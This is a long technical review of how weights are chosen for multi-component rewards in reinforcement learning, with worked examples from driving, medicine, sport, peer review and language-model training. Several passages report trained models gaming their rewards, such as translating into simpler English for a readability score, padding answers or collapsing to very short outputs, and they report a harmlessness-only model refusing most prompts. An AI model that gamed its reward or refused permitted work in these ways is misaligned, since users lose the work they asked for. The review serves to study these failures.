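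The third remedy combines the other two. In each round, the reward covers the attributes where extra effort currently adds the most and the least utility, and the machine holds the rest fixed. In the example, these are revenue, at 1, and well-being, at 7. Maximising their sum brings both to 5 and the total to its optimum of 20 in one round. This process is guaranteed to reach the best result only if people know the true value of each attribute in the current state, which is far more than most developers know about ethics.

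### Fixed weights when priorities vary

Even a complete set of correctly weighted components can become outdated, because the right weights may differ from one use to the next. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, give the example of a public transport system that has to balance travel time against pollution. The price of pollution credits changes constantly, so the planners might compute a set of policies in advance and pick one when they know the day's price. Roijers and colleagues also note that people often find it easier to choose between real alternatives than to set weights for hypothetical trade-offs.

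Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, applies this reasoning to language models by comparing two systems. One trains on a fixed set of weights. The other keeps the starting model and selects the best response once the weights for a particular use are known. Gans proves that the fixed system does worse on average if the starting model has finitely many possible responses, the KL penalty is weak enough, and the best response under the training weights differs from the best response under some other weights that might apply.

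The two medical answers show the size of the loss. Suppose half of all users need the outcome-minded weights, which give A 0.81 and B 0.66, and the other half need the ethics-minded weights, which give A 0.58 and B 0.77.

| System | Answer given | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the outcome-minded weights | A to everyone | 0.695 |
| Trained on the average of the two sets | B to everyone | 0.715 |
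| Selects after seeing the weights | A to half, B to half | 0.790 |

Averaging the weights recovers only a fifth of the loss, because one answer can't suit both groups.

The comparison favours selection because only the selector is given the user's weights. It also leaves out models that receive the weights as input and separate models for different domains, either of which might recover much of the loss. The selector in the theorem can choose from every possible response without having to generate any. A real selector has to generate candidates, and if the best response has a 1 per cent chance of appearing, it needs about 300 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of producing it at least once.

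Gans accepts that training on fixed weights can be better when time or computing costs allow only a few candidates. Gans also proves that training can't reduce average welfare if the objective stays the same and the reward measures it correctly. When developers have to fix the weights despite uncertain priorities, Gans recommends a stronger KL penalty, which keeps more alternative responses available.

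## How people choose weights in different domains

Gans's comparison assumes that the right weights for each use are known, but in practice someone has to find them. Developers may adjust the weights until the trained system behaves well, ask experts structured questions, fit the weights to choices people have already made, or try a range of weights and compare the trade-offs. The value judgement enters at a different step in each method, and some of these steps are much easier to inspect than others.

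### Trial and error

Most reinforcement learning practitioners tune rewards by hand. They pick some weights, train an agent, watch what it does, then change the weights and train again. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 experts and found that 92 per cent had used trial and error for their most recent reward. Weights chosen this way can overfit, working in one training setup but failing in others.

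Booth and colleagues used a small grid world in which an agent should stay fed as much of the time as possible but can eat only when it isn't thirsty. The reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. The researchers trained agents on 5,196 versions of the reward and ranked the versions by how long the agents stayed fed. They then repeated the training with a different discount factor, the setting that controls how much later rewards count. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Changing the learning algorithm altered the ranking about as much. Across 107 rewards written by experts, the correlations between pairs of algorithms ranged from −0.08 to 0.25.

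The researchers also gave 30 people with a background in reinforcement learning, most of them PhD students, an hour to design a reward for the same game. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easier layouts, 15 had passed over an earlier reward that did much better with at least one standard algorithm. Sixteen of the 30 submitted a reward whose best policy was wrong in some layouts.

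The main cause was that participants tended to judge how good each situation was without considering that rewards add up. One participant reasoned that being hungry but not thirsty is fairly good and gave it a reward of 0.3. The best policy under that reward was to stay at the water and drink forever, collecting 0.3 at almost every step. An agent that earns a reward at every turn of a conversation could also collect reward this way if the rewards add up, but a language model that gets one score for a complete answer can't.

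Better feedback may make hand-tuning less haphazard. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, asked 11 practitioners to tune the eight weights in Lunar Lander, a simple game about landing a spacecraft between two flags. A domain expert, who was one of the researchers, had compared pairs of video clips and marked the better landing in each. The participants had to find weights that agreed with the expert. All of them could see the total reward that their weights gave each clip, and six of them also saw a score for overall agreement:

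agreement = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X) × (P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that the reward and the expert rank the same way, and Q is the number they rank in opposite ways. X counts pairs that tie only under the reward, and Y counts pairs that tie only for the expert. If P is 12, Q is 3 and there are no ties, the score is 9 / 15, or 0.6.

Agents trained on the final weights landed on the pad in 63 per cent of attempts when the designer had seen the score and in 20 per cent when the designer hadn't (p = 0.042, one-sided test). People with the score also reported a 30 per cent lower workload. But the groups were small and the results within them varied widely. Without the score, the mean success rate across five people was 0.20 with a standard error of 0.20, which is only possible if one person's weights worked almost every time and the other four people's almost never did. People changed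 their weights 44 times on average with the score and 50 times without it, so it didn't save much labour. The score measures agreement with one expert, so it can't be used to judge whether that expert's priorities were sensible.

### Working out what the weights imply

Developers can check some weights without training anything, by calculating which choices would score highest. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 papers on self-driving cars and examined ten closely. All eight teams that described their design process had used trial and error. For nine of the ten reward functions, the researchers could compare a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. Seven of the nine gave the crash a higher total. This can happen when the reward for half a journey is larger than the penalty for a crash.

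The researchers then asked how often a car could crash before the reward favoured leaving it parked. If p is the chance of arriving safely, the break-even point is where

total for parking = p × total for arriving + (1 − p) × total for crashing

Suppose a car earns 0 for staying parked and 100 for arriving, and ends with a total of −50 if it crashes halfway. Driving and parking have the same expected reward when the probability of arriving safely is one third, which means two crashes for every safe arrival. On a 10-kilometre route, that is one crash every 10 kilometres driven. To move the break-even point to one crash per million kilometres, a developer would have to set the total for crashing at about −10 million. Few people would choose −50 after seeing the break-even crash rate per kilometre, though it may look reasonable next to a reward of 100.

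All nine published driving rewards would give a car a higher score for driving than for parking even if it crashed as often as a drunk American aged 16 or 17. Under the strictest, this would hold even if the car crashed 2,000 times as often as the researchers' rough estimate for such a driver. Real-world standards don't apply to one of the nine, which came from a racing game, but they do apply to the other eight.

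Small collision penalties are useful early in training, when the car crashes constantly and a realistic penalty may teach it that the best policy is never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a low weight on collisions and raising it to its true value as the car improves, so that the temporary weight helps the car learn without becoming part of the goal. They also warn about components that overlap. A reward that penalizes both collisions and repair costs counts damage to the car twice, which gives that damage more weight than either penalty does alone.

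### Asking experts

Experts can set weights directly, as HealthBench's physicians did when they gave each criterion up to 10 points. But when experts rate a component's importance in the abstract, their answers leave out how much the component can vary. Swing weighting, a method from decision analysis, includes this range by asking how important it is to move each component from its worst level to its best.

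Suppose a hospital is choosing among several versions of a medical assistant. The share of correct diagnoses runs from 70 to 90 per cent, the number of consent errors from 10 down to 2 per 1,000 conversations, and the average patient rating from 3 to 4 out of 5. The procedure is as follows:

1. The experts imagine a version that is worst on everything: 70 per cent, 10 errors and a rating of 3.
2. They choose the one component they would most like to move from its worst level to its best. If they choose diagnosis, that swing gets 100 points.
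3. They rate the other swings against it. Suppose cutting consent errors from 10 to 2 gets 60 points and raising the rating from 3 to 4 gets 40.
4. Dividing by the total of 200 gives weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, for scores rescaled so that the worst level is 0 and the best is 1.

Under these weights, one fewer consent error per 1,000 conversations is worth as much as a gain of 1.5 percentage points in diagnostic accuracy, and the experts can say whether they accept that trade-off.

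If every version instead makes between 6 and 10 consent errors, the swing is half as large. It gets 30 points if each error matters equally, and the weight on consent falls from 0.3 to about 0.18. The experts' values haven't changed, and one fewer error is still worth 1.5 percentage points. If the hospital had only asked how important consent is, the experts would probably have given the same answer both times, and one of the two sets of weights would have been wrong.

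The Delphi method deals with a different problem, which is that the most senior or confident person in a group can sway the rest. Experts answer separately, a coordinator shows everyone a summary of the answers, and the experts revise their own over several rounds. Hu, Liu and Pei (2026), in *Adaptive training load optimization for sprinters via offline reinforcement learning*, used three rounds with three certified strength and conditioning coaches to set the reward for a system that suggests a sprinter's next training session:

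R = 5 × performance gain + 3 × adaptation − 2 × risk flag − 10 × fatigue event − 0.5 × excess fatigue

The performance gain is the day's relative improvement in a 30-metre sprint and a jump test. The risk flag is 1 if the athlete's recent training load is too high compared with the longer-term load, or if heart rate variability has fallen for at least three days. A fatigue event requires at least three warning signs to last three days.

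If the performance gain is expressed as a fraction, a 1 per cent improvement adds only 0.05 to the reward, while one risk flag subtracts 2, which is forty times as much, even though the weight on performance is two and a half times the weight on the risk flag. The coaches may have intended such a cautious reward, but the weights alone don't show whether they did. A swing question about a typical day's improvement would have made their intention explicit.

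Hu and colleagues then refined the weights with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from the decisions people make. This moves the weights towards what coaches already do, which could make them better or worse, depending on whether the coaches' practice is better than their stated priorities. The paper gives only one set of weights, so readers can't tell how much this changed the coaches' original weights.

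In a retrospective comparison of two squads of 35 sprinters, the squad whose coach used the system improved by 0.24 seconds more over 100 metres and had no fatigue events, compared with seven in the other squad. Hu and colleagues stress that they can't attribute these differences to the system, because they didn't assign athletes at random and the coach could change or reject any suggestion. The fatigue events are also a weak test of the weights, because the reward included a penalty for them. Injuries, which had no term of their own in the reward, were about equal, at five and four.

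### Fitting weights to choices

Developers can also infer the weights from people's choices between results, as Mu and colleagues did with ranked responses for OpenAI's rule-based rewards. Weights fitted this way can be far from what anyone wanted.

In *REMOR*, Taechoyotin and Acuna (2025) trained a model to write peer reviews of scientific papers. Their reward had nine components. Eight measured how much of a review consisted of things like criticism, praise, examples and suggestions, and the ninth, METEOR, measured how closely the review's wording overlapped with the paper's. They found the weights using votes from people who had compared pairs of reviews and said which was better overall. When the weights were rescaled to sum to 9, METEOR got 8.67, suggestions got 0.16, comments on importance got 0.11, and each of the other six components, including criticism, got the minimum of 0.01.

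Part of this imbalance comes from the scores' different ranges. The overlap score peaked at about 0.1 during training, while the suggestions score reached about 0.46 in the finished model. Multiplying each weight by its score cuts the ratio of overlap to suggestions from 54 to 1 to about 12 to 1, which is still very lopsided.

The weights also depended on the fitting method. Before rescaling, a standard Bradley-Terry fit gave criticism a weight of −0.20, and the version the researchers adopted gave it 0. A third method, which looked for weights that satisfied the votes as constraints, gave it 0.79, the second-highest weight. All three used the same small set of votes, with 130 samples in the cross-validation. The researchers ruled out negative weights because they didn't consider them sensible, and chose the version that best predicted the votes. That was reasonable, but it means the votes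 alone weren't enough to determine whether a good review should criticise.

Taechoyotin and Acuna trained one model with weights fitted to human choices and another with equal weights on all nine components. The first model wrote long, repetitive reviews, which they attribute to the fitted weights' emphasis on overlap. They judged the equal-weight model better, but they didn't run a blinded comparison with human readers, so this is only their opinion. The human choices were votes for the better of two existing reviews, so they can't show what will happen when a model pushes one feature much further than any human reviewer would.

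Muslimani and colleagues also turned their agreement score into a training objective, so that they could fit rewards directly to preferences instead of tuning them. In Lunar Lander and two simulated robot tasks, these rewards matched or beat rewards trained with the usual Bradley-Terry loss. The method assumes that some reward of the chosen form can reproduce all the expert's preferences, which is a strong assumption when the preferences come from a panel whose members disagree.

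### Showing the trade-offs

A developer who doesn't want to choose one set of weights can compute the results for several and let someone else choose. Theodorou, Glass and colleagues (2024), in *FRAMM*, did this for a system that selects sites for clinical trials, where the sites that recruit the most patients often have predominantly white populations. The reward is

R = enrolment score + λ × diversity score

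The researchers tried λ values of 0, 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and 8. The enrolment score is the number of patients at the chosen sites minus the number at the rejected sites, divided by the total. The diversity score is the entropy of the enrolled group across six racial categories, which is highest when all six are the same size.

Both scores are hard for a trial sponsor to interpret, but λ is easy to convert into the number of patients worth giving up for more diversity. In one multiple sclerosis trial, the system raised the entropy from 1.240 to 1.362 compared with a system that considered only enrolment. The 20 candidate sites had 227 patients in total. At λ = 1, a gain of that size justifies giving up about 14 patients. At λ = 4 it justifies giving up about 55, and at λ = 8 about 111, nearly half of those available. The system didn't have to give up any patients in this trial, because the sites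 it found were more diverse and also recruited more patients.

The curve of results lets sponsors see what they would give up for each step towards diversity, and Theodorou and colleagues let the user choose a point on it. However, because the reward is a weighted sum, the curve may leave out some good compromises. Every point also uses the same definition of diversity, so a sponsor who wanted enrolment to match the population that has the disease would need a different score, which no value of λ provides.

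*Balancing Act* (Verma, Boehmer and colleagues, 2024) lets people choose a rule for trade-offs instead of a weight. Its example is a programme run by ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit that sends health information to mothers by automated phone message. Health workers can call only some of the participants to keep them listening (210 out of 2,100 at a time in the study). A worker types a request such as "prioritise older participants and those with low incomes". A language model then writes 20 candidate rewards as code, and a simulation scores how well each one serves each group. The trade-off rule, called a welfare function, turns each candidate's group scores into one number, and the candidate with the best number is selected.

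Suppose three candidate rewards have these scores for the two groups:

| Candidate | Older | Low income | Sum (utilitarian) | Product (Nash) | Minimum (egalitarian) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.20 | **1.20** | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.45 | 1.15 | **0.32** | 0.45 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | **0.50** |

Each rule leads to a different reward. Under the utilitarian rule, a large enough gain for one group can outweigh a poor result for the other. The egalitarian rule depends only on the result for the group that does worse, and the Nash rule falls between the two. A health worker may well have a view on which rule is fair, even without knowing whether a weight should be 0.4 or 0.6.

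In simulations that combined real records with invented effects of the phone calls, all three rules produced rewards that served the two groups better than rewards that a language model both wrote and selected. The separate selection step also made side effects easier to control. Instructing the language model alone to avoid shifting benefits among other groups barely reduced the shift and eliminated the gain to the requested groups. Adding this aim to the welfare function as another score cut the shift by about two thirds and kept the gain.

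### Sensitivity and hard limits

In medicine, several of these weaknesses can affect patients at once. In *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, Zhao (2026) argues that researchers should treat sensitivity to the reward as a primary analysis. If a small change in the reward leads to a qualitatively different policy, Zhao writes, the study "has discovered a specification problem, not selected a winner". This is a recommendation about method from a narrative review, not a measured result. Two recent medical studies show what such an analysis can reveal.

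Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, trained the same algorithm on records of 25,370 intensive care stays with four different rewards. One was based only on survival, two added standard measures of the patient's condition, and the last came from a language model's ratings of hospital discharge summaries. Survival was associated about equally with treatment that matched the discharge-summary policy and treatment that matched the survival-based policy. The two policies differed more in their associations with recovery and with how much treatment patients received. Training on survival alone and reporting only mortality would not have shown this difference. These are associations in past records, and the discharge-summary policy's good results on recovery are unsurprising because the ratings already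 took recovery into account.

Melehy, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Liver transplant donor-recipient matching with offline reinforcement learning*, tried penalties of −2, −4 and −8 for a transplant that fails within a year. In their final reward, a successful transplant earned 1 and a death on the waiting list earned −1. For a patient who would otherwise die waiting, and leaving aside the smaller rewards along the way, the penalty sets the lowest chance of success at which a transplant is worthwhile: 33 per cent at −2, 60 per cent at −4 and 78 per cent at −8. Surgeons could debate these thresholds much more usefully than the penalties themselves. The researchers chose −4, the best setting in their search. They explain that a failed transplant is the worst outcome because it effectively loses at least two lives, the recipient's and that of another patient who could have had the organ.

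Zhao also argues that hard clinical exclusions should not appear only as large penalties, because a policy can learn to accept a penalty in exchange for reward elsewhere. Suppose a forbidden drug combination carries a 1,000-point penalty. A policy that prescribes it once in 10,000 cases loses an average of 0.1 points per case, which an average gain of 0.2 points elsewhere would outweigh. Removing the combination from the available actions prevents the policy from prescribing it. In sport, Hu and colleagues similarly removed 22 of 84 combinations of training type, intensity and volume as implausible before training the policy.

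The argument about sensitivity applies easily to other fields. The peer review study may be the clearest case, because its three fits differed on something as basic as criticism. Booth and colleagues' results suggest varying the training settings as well as the reward. This is difficult for large language models because each new set of weights requires another training run. Re-scoring saved responses with different weights, as *Beyond Outcome Rewards* did, is a first check that takes much less compute, although it can't show how a model would change after thousands of updates.

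Hard exclusions are harder to transfer. A self-driving car can eliminate collision risk only by staying parked, so its designers need an explicit tolerance for risk, such as a number of kilometres per crash. They can still forbid particular actions. In trial site selection, Theodorou and colleagues reject minimum percentages for each group because, with a fixed number of sites, these would cap total enrolment. A chatbot has too many possible responses for its designers to list them and remove the bad ones. A veto during training, such as the one in *DOCTOR-R1*, is still a low score that is averaged with others, so the trained model may keep a small chance of triggering it if that improves scores on other responses. A true exclusion needs a separate check on each answer before anyone sees it, and that check will miss some cases.

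### Who decides

Zhao wants researchers to document who chose the objective, whose outcomes count and which safety rules nobody may break. The table shows who chose the objective in each example from a real domain and which alternatives each team compared.

| Domain | Who set the weights | What the researchers compared |
|---|---|---|
| Self-driving cars (eight teams that replied to Knox and colleagues) | The research teams | Successive versions, until the car learned to drive acceptably |
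| Sprint training (Hu and colleagues) | Three coaches, then an algorithm fitted to training records | A squad using the system and a squad using conventional plans |
| Peer review (Taechoyotin and Acuna) | Voters, through a statistical model that the researchers chose | Fitted weights and equal weights |
| Trial sites (Theodorou and colleagues) | The user, who picks a point on the curve | Six weights on one measure of diversity |
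| Public health calls (Verma and colleagues) | The user, who picks a welfare function | Three welfare functions, in simulation |
| Liver transplants (Melehy and colleagues) | The researchers, who aimed to reflect a clinician's view | A grid of 48 combinations of reward values |
| Sepsis (Tan and colleagues) | A language model's ratings, which three clinicians checked on a sample | Four rewards with the same algorithm |

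The coaches had the clearest authority, because they knowingly set weights for a decision they already make as part of their job, though the athletes bear the risk of injury. The voters in the peer review study had much less say than the table suggests. They judged which review was better, but nobody asked them whether text overlap should decide almost the whole reward. The doctors who wrote the discharge summaries also had little say, since they were writing to record a patient's care, not to set goals for a machine.

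For driving, Knox and colleagues list passengers, pedestrians, cyclists, manufacturers and regulators among the people with a stake in the reward, and note that the right balance may differ by region. They found no research on how to measure how well a reward serves such a group. The teams they contacted had tried many weights, but only to get the car to learn, not to find out whether a cyclist and a manufacturer would accept the same trade-off between speed and risk.

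## Experiments that change the weights

The most direct way to learn what a weight does is to change it, train again and compare the two models. In tests that set helpfulness against harmlessness, raising a component's weight usually increases that component. But it can have almost no effect when one component is much easier to satisfy than another, or its scores vary much more. A component can even fall during training while its weight is positive.

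### Sweeps between helpfulness and harmlessness

In *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested weights of 0.2, 0.35, 0.5, 0.65 and 0.8 on helpfulness, with the remainder on harmlessness. They trained four models of about 4 billion parameters, two from the Qwen3 family and two from Gemma 3, on pairs of responses that people had judged separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. Their method learns directly from the pairs without computing a reward, so the weights multiply training losses instead of scores. The trained models fall along a trade-off curve between helpfulness and harmlessness. In a similar test on summaries, with weights on quality and brevity, plain weighting generally improved the component with the larger weight at the expense of the other. Some of that conflict came from the data, because the better summary was the longer one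 in 60 per cent of the pairs.

Takakura, Wachi and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO*, varied the same two weights in reinforcement learning on a version of Alpaca 7B. They adjusted the KL penalty during training so that every model ended up about equally far from its starting version. Otherwise, some weights might have let the model move further, and the comparison would have mixed the effect of the weights with the effect of that extra distance. They then scored the results with larger reward models than those used in training.

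Takakura and colleagues also trained a model on a weighted sum of two conflicting rewards, one for responses close to a length of 50 and one for responses close to 150. Each reward fell with the square of the distance from its target. At equal weights the best single length is 100, and the trained model produced mostly medium-length responses. A weight of 0.8 on the shorter target would move the best length to 70. Changing the weight shifts the best length smoothly, but people who want short answers and people who want long ones all get something in between. The researchers therefore trained a model to give varied responses, from which a later step picks the best for each user. On helpfulness and harmlessness, this gave better trade-offs than the weighted sum when the later step could choose among four responses, but no improvement when the model gave only one. The result fits Gans's argument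 for selecting a response after the user's weights are known.

*Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (Lu and Jiang, 2026) reports results for several sets of fixed weights on a task with precise instructions. Raising the weight on helpfulness from 0.33 to 0.55 raised the helpfulness score from 0.72 to 0.99, while the share of instructions followed fell from 0.69 to 0.61. The test scored helpfulness by word count, with full marks at 150 words, so a model could earn the higher score by padding its answers.

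Putting all the weight on one component shows the ends of the range. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization*, did this with Mistral-7B:

| Training | Helpfulness score | Harmlessness score | Harmless responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2.33 | 1.78 | 69% |
| Helpfulness only | 9.52 | −11.77 | 39% |
| Harmlessness only | −7.21 | 13.05 | 99% |

The model trained only for harmlessness refused most prompts. The scores come from the same reward models used in training, so they mainly confirm that training increased the rewards it optimized.

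All these sweeps test the direction of a change, but not whether a weight of 0.8 gives as much harmlessness as the person who chose it wanted. Li and colleagues point out that no widely used evaluation measures this.

### When one component is much easier

A model can easily be harmless by refusing everything, but this makes it much less helpful. Liu and colleagues tested rewards for solving a competition mathematics problem and for keeping the response within 4,000 tokens, two goals that differ in difficulty even more than helpfulness and harmlessness do.

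Their method, GDPO, normalises each reward component within the group before adding them, so passing two checks earns a larger advantage than passing one. Liu and colleagues also tested GRPO without its division by the standard deviation, which separates these cases too. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools in a required format, five times with each method. GRPO reached 30.2 per cent accuracy, with 76.3 per cent of outputs in the right format, and GDPO reached 32.8 and 80.7 per cent. GRPO without the division reached 29.3 per cent accuracy, and the model never learned the format. The correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3 and the format reward only from 0 to 1, so without rescaling, format differences were probably too small to have much effect on training.

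For the weight test, they trained DeepSeek-R1-7B, a small reasoning model, with the weight on correctness fixed at 1 and the weight on length ranging from 1 down to 0.25. They then repeated the test with a gate that gave a response credit for its length only if its answer was correct. The table gives results on AIME, a hard mathematics exam. Before this training, the model got 55.4 per cent of answers right and exceeded the length limit 85.6 per cent of the time.

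| Length credit | Length weight | GRPO: correct | GRPO: too long | GDPO: correct | GDPO: too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any answer | 1.00 | 50.2% | 2.1% | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| Any answer | 0.75 | 51.2% | 2.5% | 54.4% | 1.5% |
| Any answer | 0.50 | 52.1% | 2.3% | 53.8% | 0.8% |
| Any answer | 0.25 | 53.3% | 4.9% | 54.7% | 3.9% |
| Correct answers only | 1.00 | 53.3% | 29.2% | 57.7% | 12.3% |
| Correct answers only | 0.75 | 55.5% | 38.3% | 56.0% | 31.9% |
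| Correct answers only | 0.50 | 56.5% | 43.8% | 57.7% | 32.1% |
| Correct answers only | 0.25 | 56.8% | 51.2% | 57.7% | 32.8% |

Without the gate, cutting the length weight to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often the model broke the limit. Violations fell slightly between 0.75 and 0.5. At 0.25 they rose clearly but stayed far below the untrained model's rate. The small effect is probably because the model learns to be brief very early. Once all 16 attempts at a problem are short enough, their length scores are identical, so the length score has no effect on the advantages at any weight. GRPO's normalisation can also cancel the effect of a smaller weight when the attempts differ only in length.

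However, the length weight did have some effect under GRPO, where accuracy on AIME rose steadily from 50.2 to 53.3 per cent as the weight fell. Liu and colleagues focus on the violations, which makes the weights look less effective than they were.

The gate made the effect of the weights more predictable, mostly for GRPO, where violations rose with each cut in the weight. For GDPO, nearly all of the change came between 1 and 0.75, and the last two cuts had almost no effect. With the gate, GDPO at a weight of 1 gave the best result in the table, scoring above the untrained model on accuracy while cutting violations from 85.6 to 12.3 per cent. The gate removes the reward for short wrong answers, but it also removes any pressure to be brief on problems that the model always gets wrong. That may be why violations stayed much higher on AIME than on MATH, an easier set of problems, where the same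 model broke the limit only 1.4 per cent of the time.

In a coding experiment, Liu and colleagues added a reward component for programs that run without errors, which amounts to raising its weight from 0 to 1. On one set of contest problems, GDPO's error rate fell from 13.2 to 2.5 per cent and the share of tests passed hardly changed. On another, the error rate fell from 36.2 to 28.0 per cent, but the share of tests passed also fell, from 48.4 to 45.1 per cent. The effect on tests passed would have been hard to predict.

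### Components with a large spread

Differences in spread can distort the weights even when the components are equally difficult. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, prove that in large groups, the correlation between a component and the GRPO advantage is

correlation = (σᵢ² + Xᵢ) / (σ × σᵢ)

Here σᵢ is the component's standard deviation, σ is the total reward's standard deviation, and Xᵢ is the sum of the component's covariances with the others. If the components are uncorrelated, the correlation with the advantage simplifies to σᵢ / σ. Two such components with standard deviations of 1 and 5 have correlations of 0.20 and 0.98, so training follows the second almost exclusively, even though the developer gave them equal weight.

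MO-GRPO normalises each component separately, as GDPO later did, but omits GDPO's final rescaling across the batch. Both components in the example then have a correlation of 0.71 with the advantage. For K uncorrelated components, each correlation is 1/√K.

Ichihara and colleagues first tried this on a simple choice among 50 actions. Three rewards favoured the same actions on average but had random noise with standard deviations of about 10, 1 and 0.1. Even though the rewards didn't conflict, the noisiest one dominated under GRPO, which raised the other two slowly or not at all. MO-GRPO raised all three.

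The consequences were more visible in a translation test, in which the researchers trained small models to translate English into easily readable Japanese, with one score for accuracy and another for readability. The readability score varied more. On a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, GRPO raised readability from 0.67 to 0.90 but lowered accuracy from 0.65 to 0.60. In one case the model rewrote a sentence in simpler English instead of translating it, and received a readability score of 0.99. MO-GRPO ended at 0.69 for readability and 0.66 for accuracy. GPT-4o mini, which was not used in training, judged MO-GRPO's translations better than the original model's 68.8 per cent of the time, and GRPO's better 35.6 per cent of the time. With two other starting models, GRPO did beat the original, but by less than MO-GRPO did.

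Normalising replaces an accidental priority among components with equal influence, which a developer may not want either. In the test with 50 actions, the component with the smallest spread was also the most reliable. But a component can also have a small spread because nearly all responses deserve the same score, and then normalising mostly amplifies the judge's errors.

### The covariance law

Lu and Jiang give a rule for predicting whether the next update will raise or lower a component. For a small update of strength η,

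change in component m ≈ η × average covariance between component m and R

The average runs over prompts, and the covariance is measured over the responses that the current model gives to each prompt. A component rises if the responses that score well on it also tend to have a high composite reward. For a weighted sum, the covariance splits into parts:

Cov(r_m, R) = w₁ × Cov(r_m, r₁) + … + w_n × Cov(r_m, r_n)

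One of these parts is the component's covariance with itself, which is its variance. Variance can't be negative, so a component's own weight always raises that component or leaves it unchanged, but the other components can lower it by more.

Suppose a model gives ten answers to a question. Five are long and correct, three are short and correct, and two are short and wrong. Correctness has a variance of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and its covariance with brevity is 0.3 − 0.8 × 0.5 = −0.10. The table shows the rewards for two sets of weights on correctness and brevity.

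| Answers | Correct | Short | R with weights 0.5, 0.5 | R with weights 0.3, 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Three | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Two | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Average | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.59 |

With equal weights, the covariance between correctness and the reward is 0.5 × 0.16 + 0.5 × (−0.10) = +0.03, so correctness rises. With weights of 0.3 and 0.7, it is 0.3 × 0.16 + 0.7 × (−0.10) = −0.022, so training lowers correctness even though correctness has a positive weight. The short wrong answers get an above-average reward, and the long correct ones get a reward well below average. At η = 0.1, one update would reduce the share of correct answers from 80 per cent to about 79.8 per cent. Correctness rises only if its weight is above about 0.38.

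The covariance changes as the model changes, so the same weights can raise a component early in training and lower it later. Lu and Jiang also show that the law still holds when methods such as GRPO cap each update, provided the caps remove little of the training signal.

The law worked less well as a warning system. On the task with precise instructions, helpfulness had a negative covariance with the reward on 42 per cent of prompts, and with equal weights it ended slightly below its starting value. But in a mathematics test, accuracy fell from 0.50 to 0.36 while almost no prompts had a negative covariance. In a summarisation test, the summaries shrank to about four tokens and their coverage of the reference text fell from 0.24 to 0.05, again with very few negative covariances. Lu and Jiang explain that the law covers a single small step. A developer therefore has good reason to worry about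 a negative covariance but can take little reassurance from a positive one.

### Nine algorithms and several base models

Lu and Jiang compared nine existing algorithms to see whether better aggregation would prevent such declines. Five combine the scores: the weighted sum, a Lagrange multiplier, a smooth form of Chebyshev scalarisation, dynamic reward weighting and a method called PAMA. The other four combine the gradients, the directions in which each component would change the model. Most experiments used models with 1.5 to 1.7 billion parameters and started with equal weights on accuracy, clarity and conciseness. Lu and Jiang counted a run as showing interference if a component fell well below its peak while another improved.

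On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, 19 of 30 runs showed interference, counting runs with the paper's own method, the tenth tested. Accuracy was always the component that fell. One model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, was also trained on each component alone, to check that the interference came from combining the components and not from reinforcement learning itself.

| Trained on | Final accuracy | Final clarity | Final conciseness | Average length in tokens |
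|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 0.54 | 0.89 | 0.60 | 505 |
| Clarity only | 0.13 | 0.95 | 0.01 | 1,020 |
| Conciseness only | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 2 |
| All three, equal weights | 0.36 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 113 |

Training on accuracy alone also produced fairly clear answers. Weighting the rewards equally made answers much shorter and slightly clearer, but reduced accuracy by a third. The conciseness score may have worsened this trade-off. It rewarded a response for being shorter than the average of all earlier responses in the run, so the target became stricter as responses got shorter.

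The base model mattered more than the choice of algorithm. Eighteen of the 19 runs with interference used one of the two Qwen2.5 models. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, only the plain weighted sum caused interference, and eight of the ten methods improved all three components. Among larger models, accuracy fell from 0.67 to 0.51 on Qwen2.5-7B-Base but rose from 0.31 to 0.80 on Qwen3-8B-Base with the same method and problems. Reward weights that work on one model may therefore fail on its successor.

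Lu and Jiang suggest that this happens because training can stall near answers that favour the easy components. In their analysis, it can stall if the starting model rarely gives the best overall answer, or if the updates from different words in a response cancel out. They couldn't check this directly because the quantities involved would take too much computation to calculate for modern language models.

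No algorithm was reliably best. Chebyshev scalarisation, which can reach compromises that a weighted sum misses, kept more accuracy than the weighted sum on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, but produced much longer answers. On the instruction task, it collapsed to one-token responses, which still satisfied 24 per cent of the instructions. Only the weighted sum, dynamic weighting and the researchers' own method kept every score on that task above 0.69.

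### Balancing gradients

Methods that combine gradients are meant to stop one component from dominating the update. Suppose a model has two adjustable parameters, and the gradients are (4, 0) for helpfulness and (0, 1) for harmlessness. Adding them gives an update of (4, 1), which improves helpfulness 16 times as fast as harmlessness. The multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) instead uses the shortest weighted average of the two gradients, about (0.24, 0.94), which improves both equally fast.

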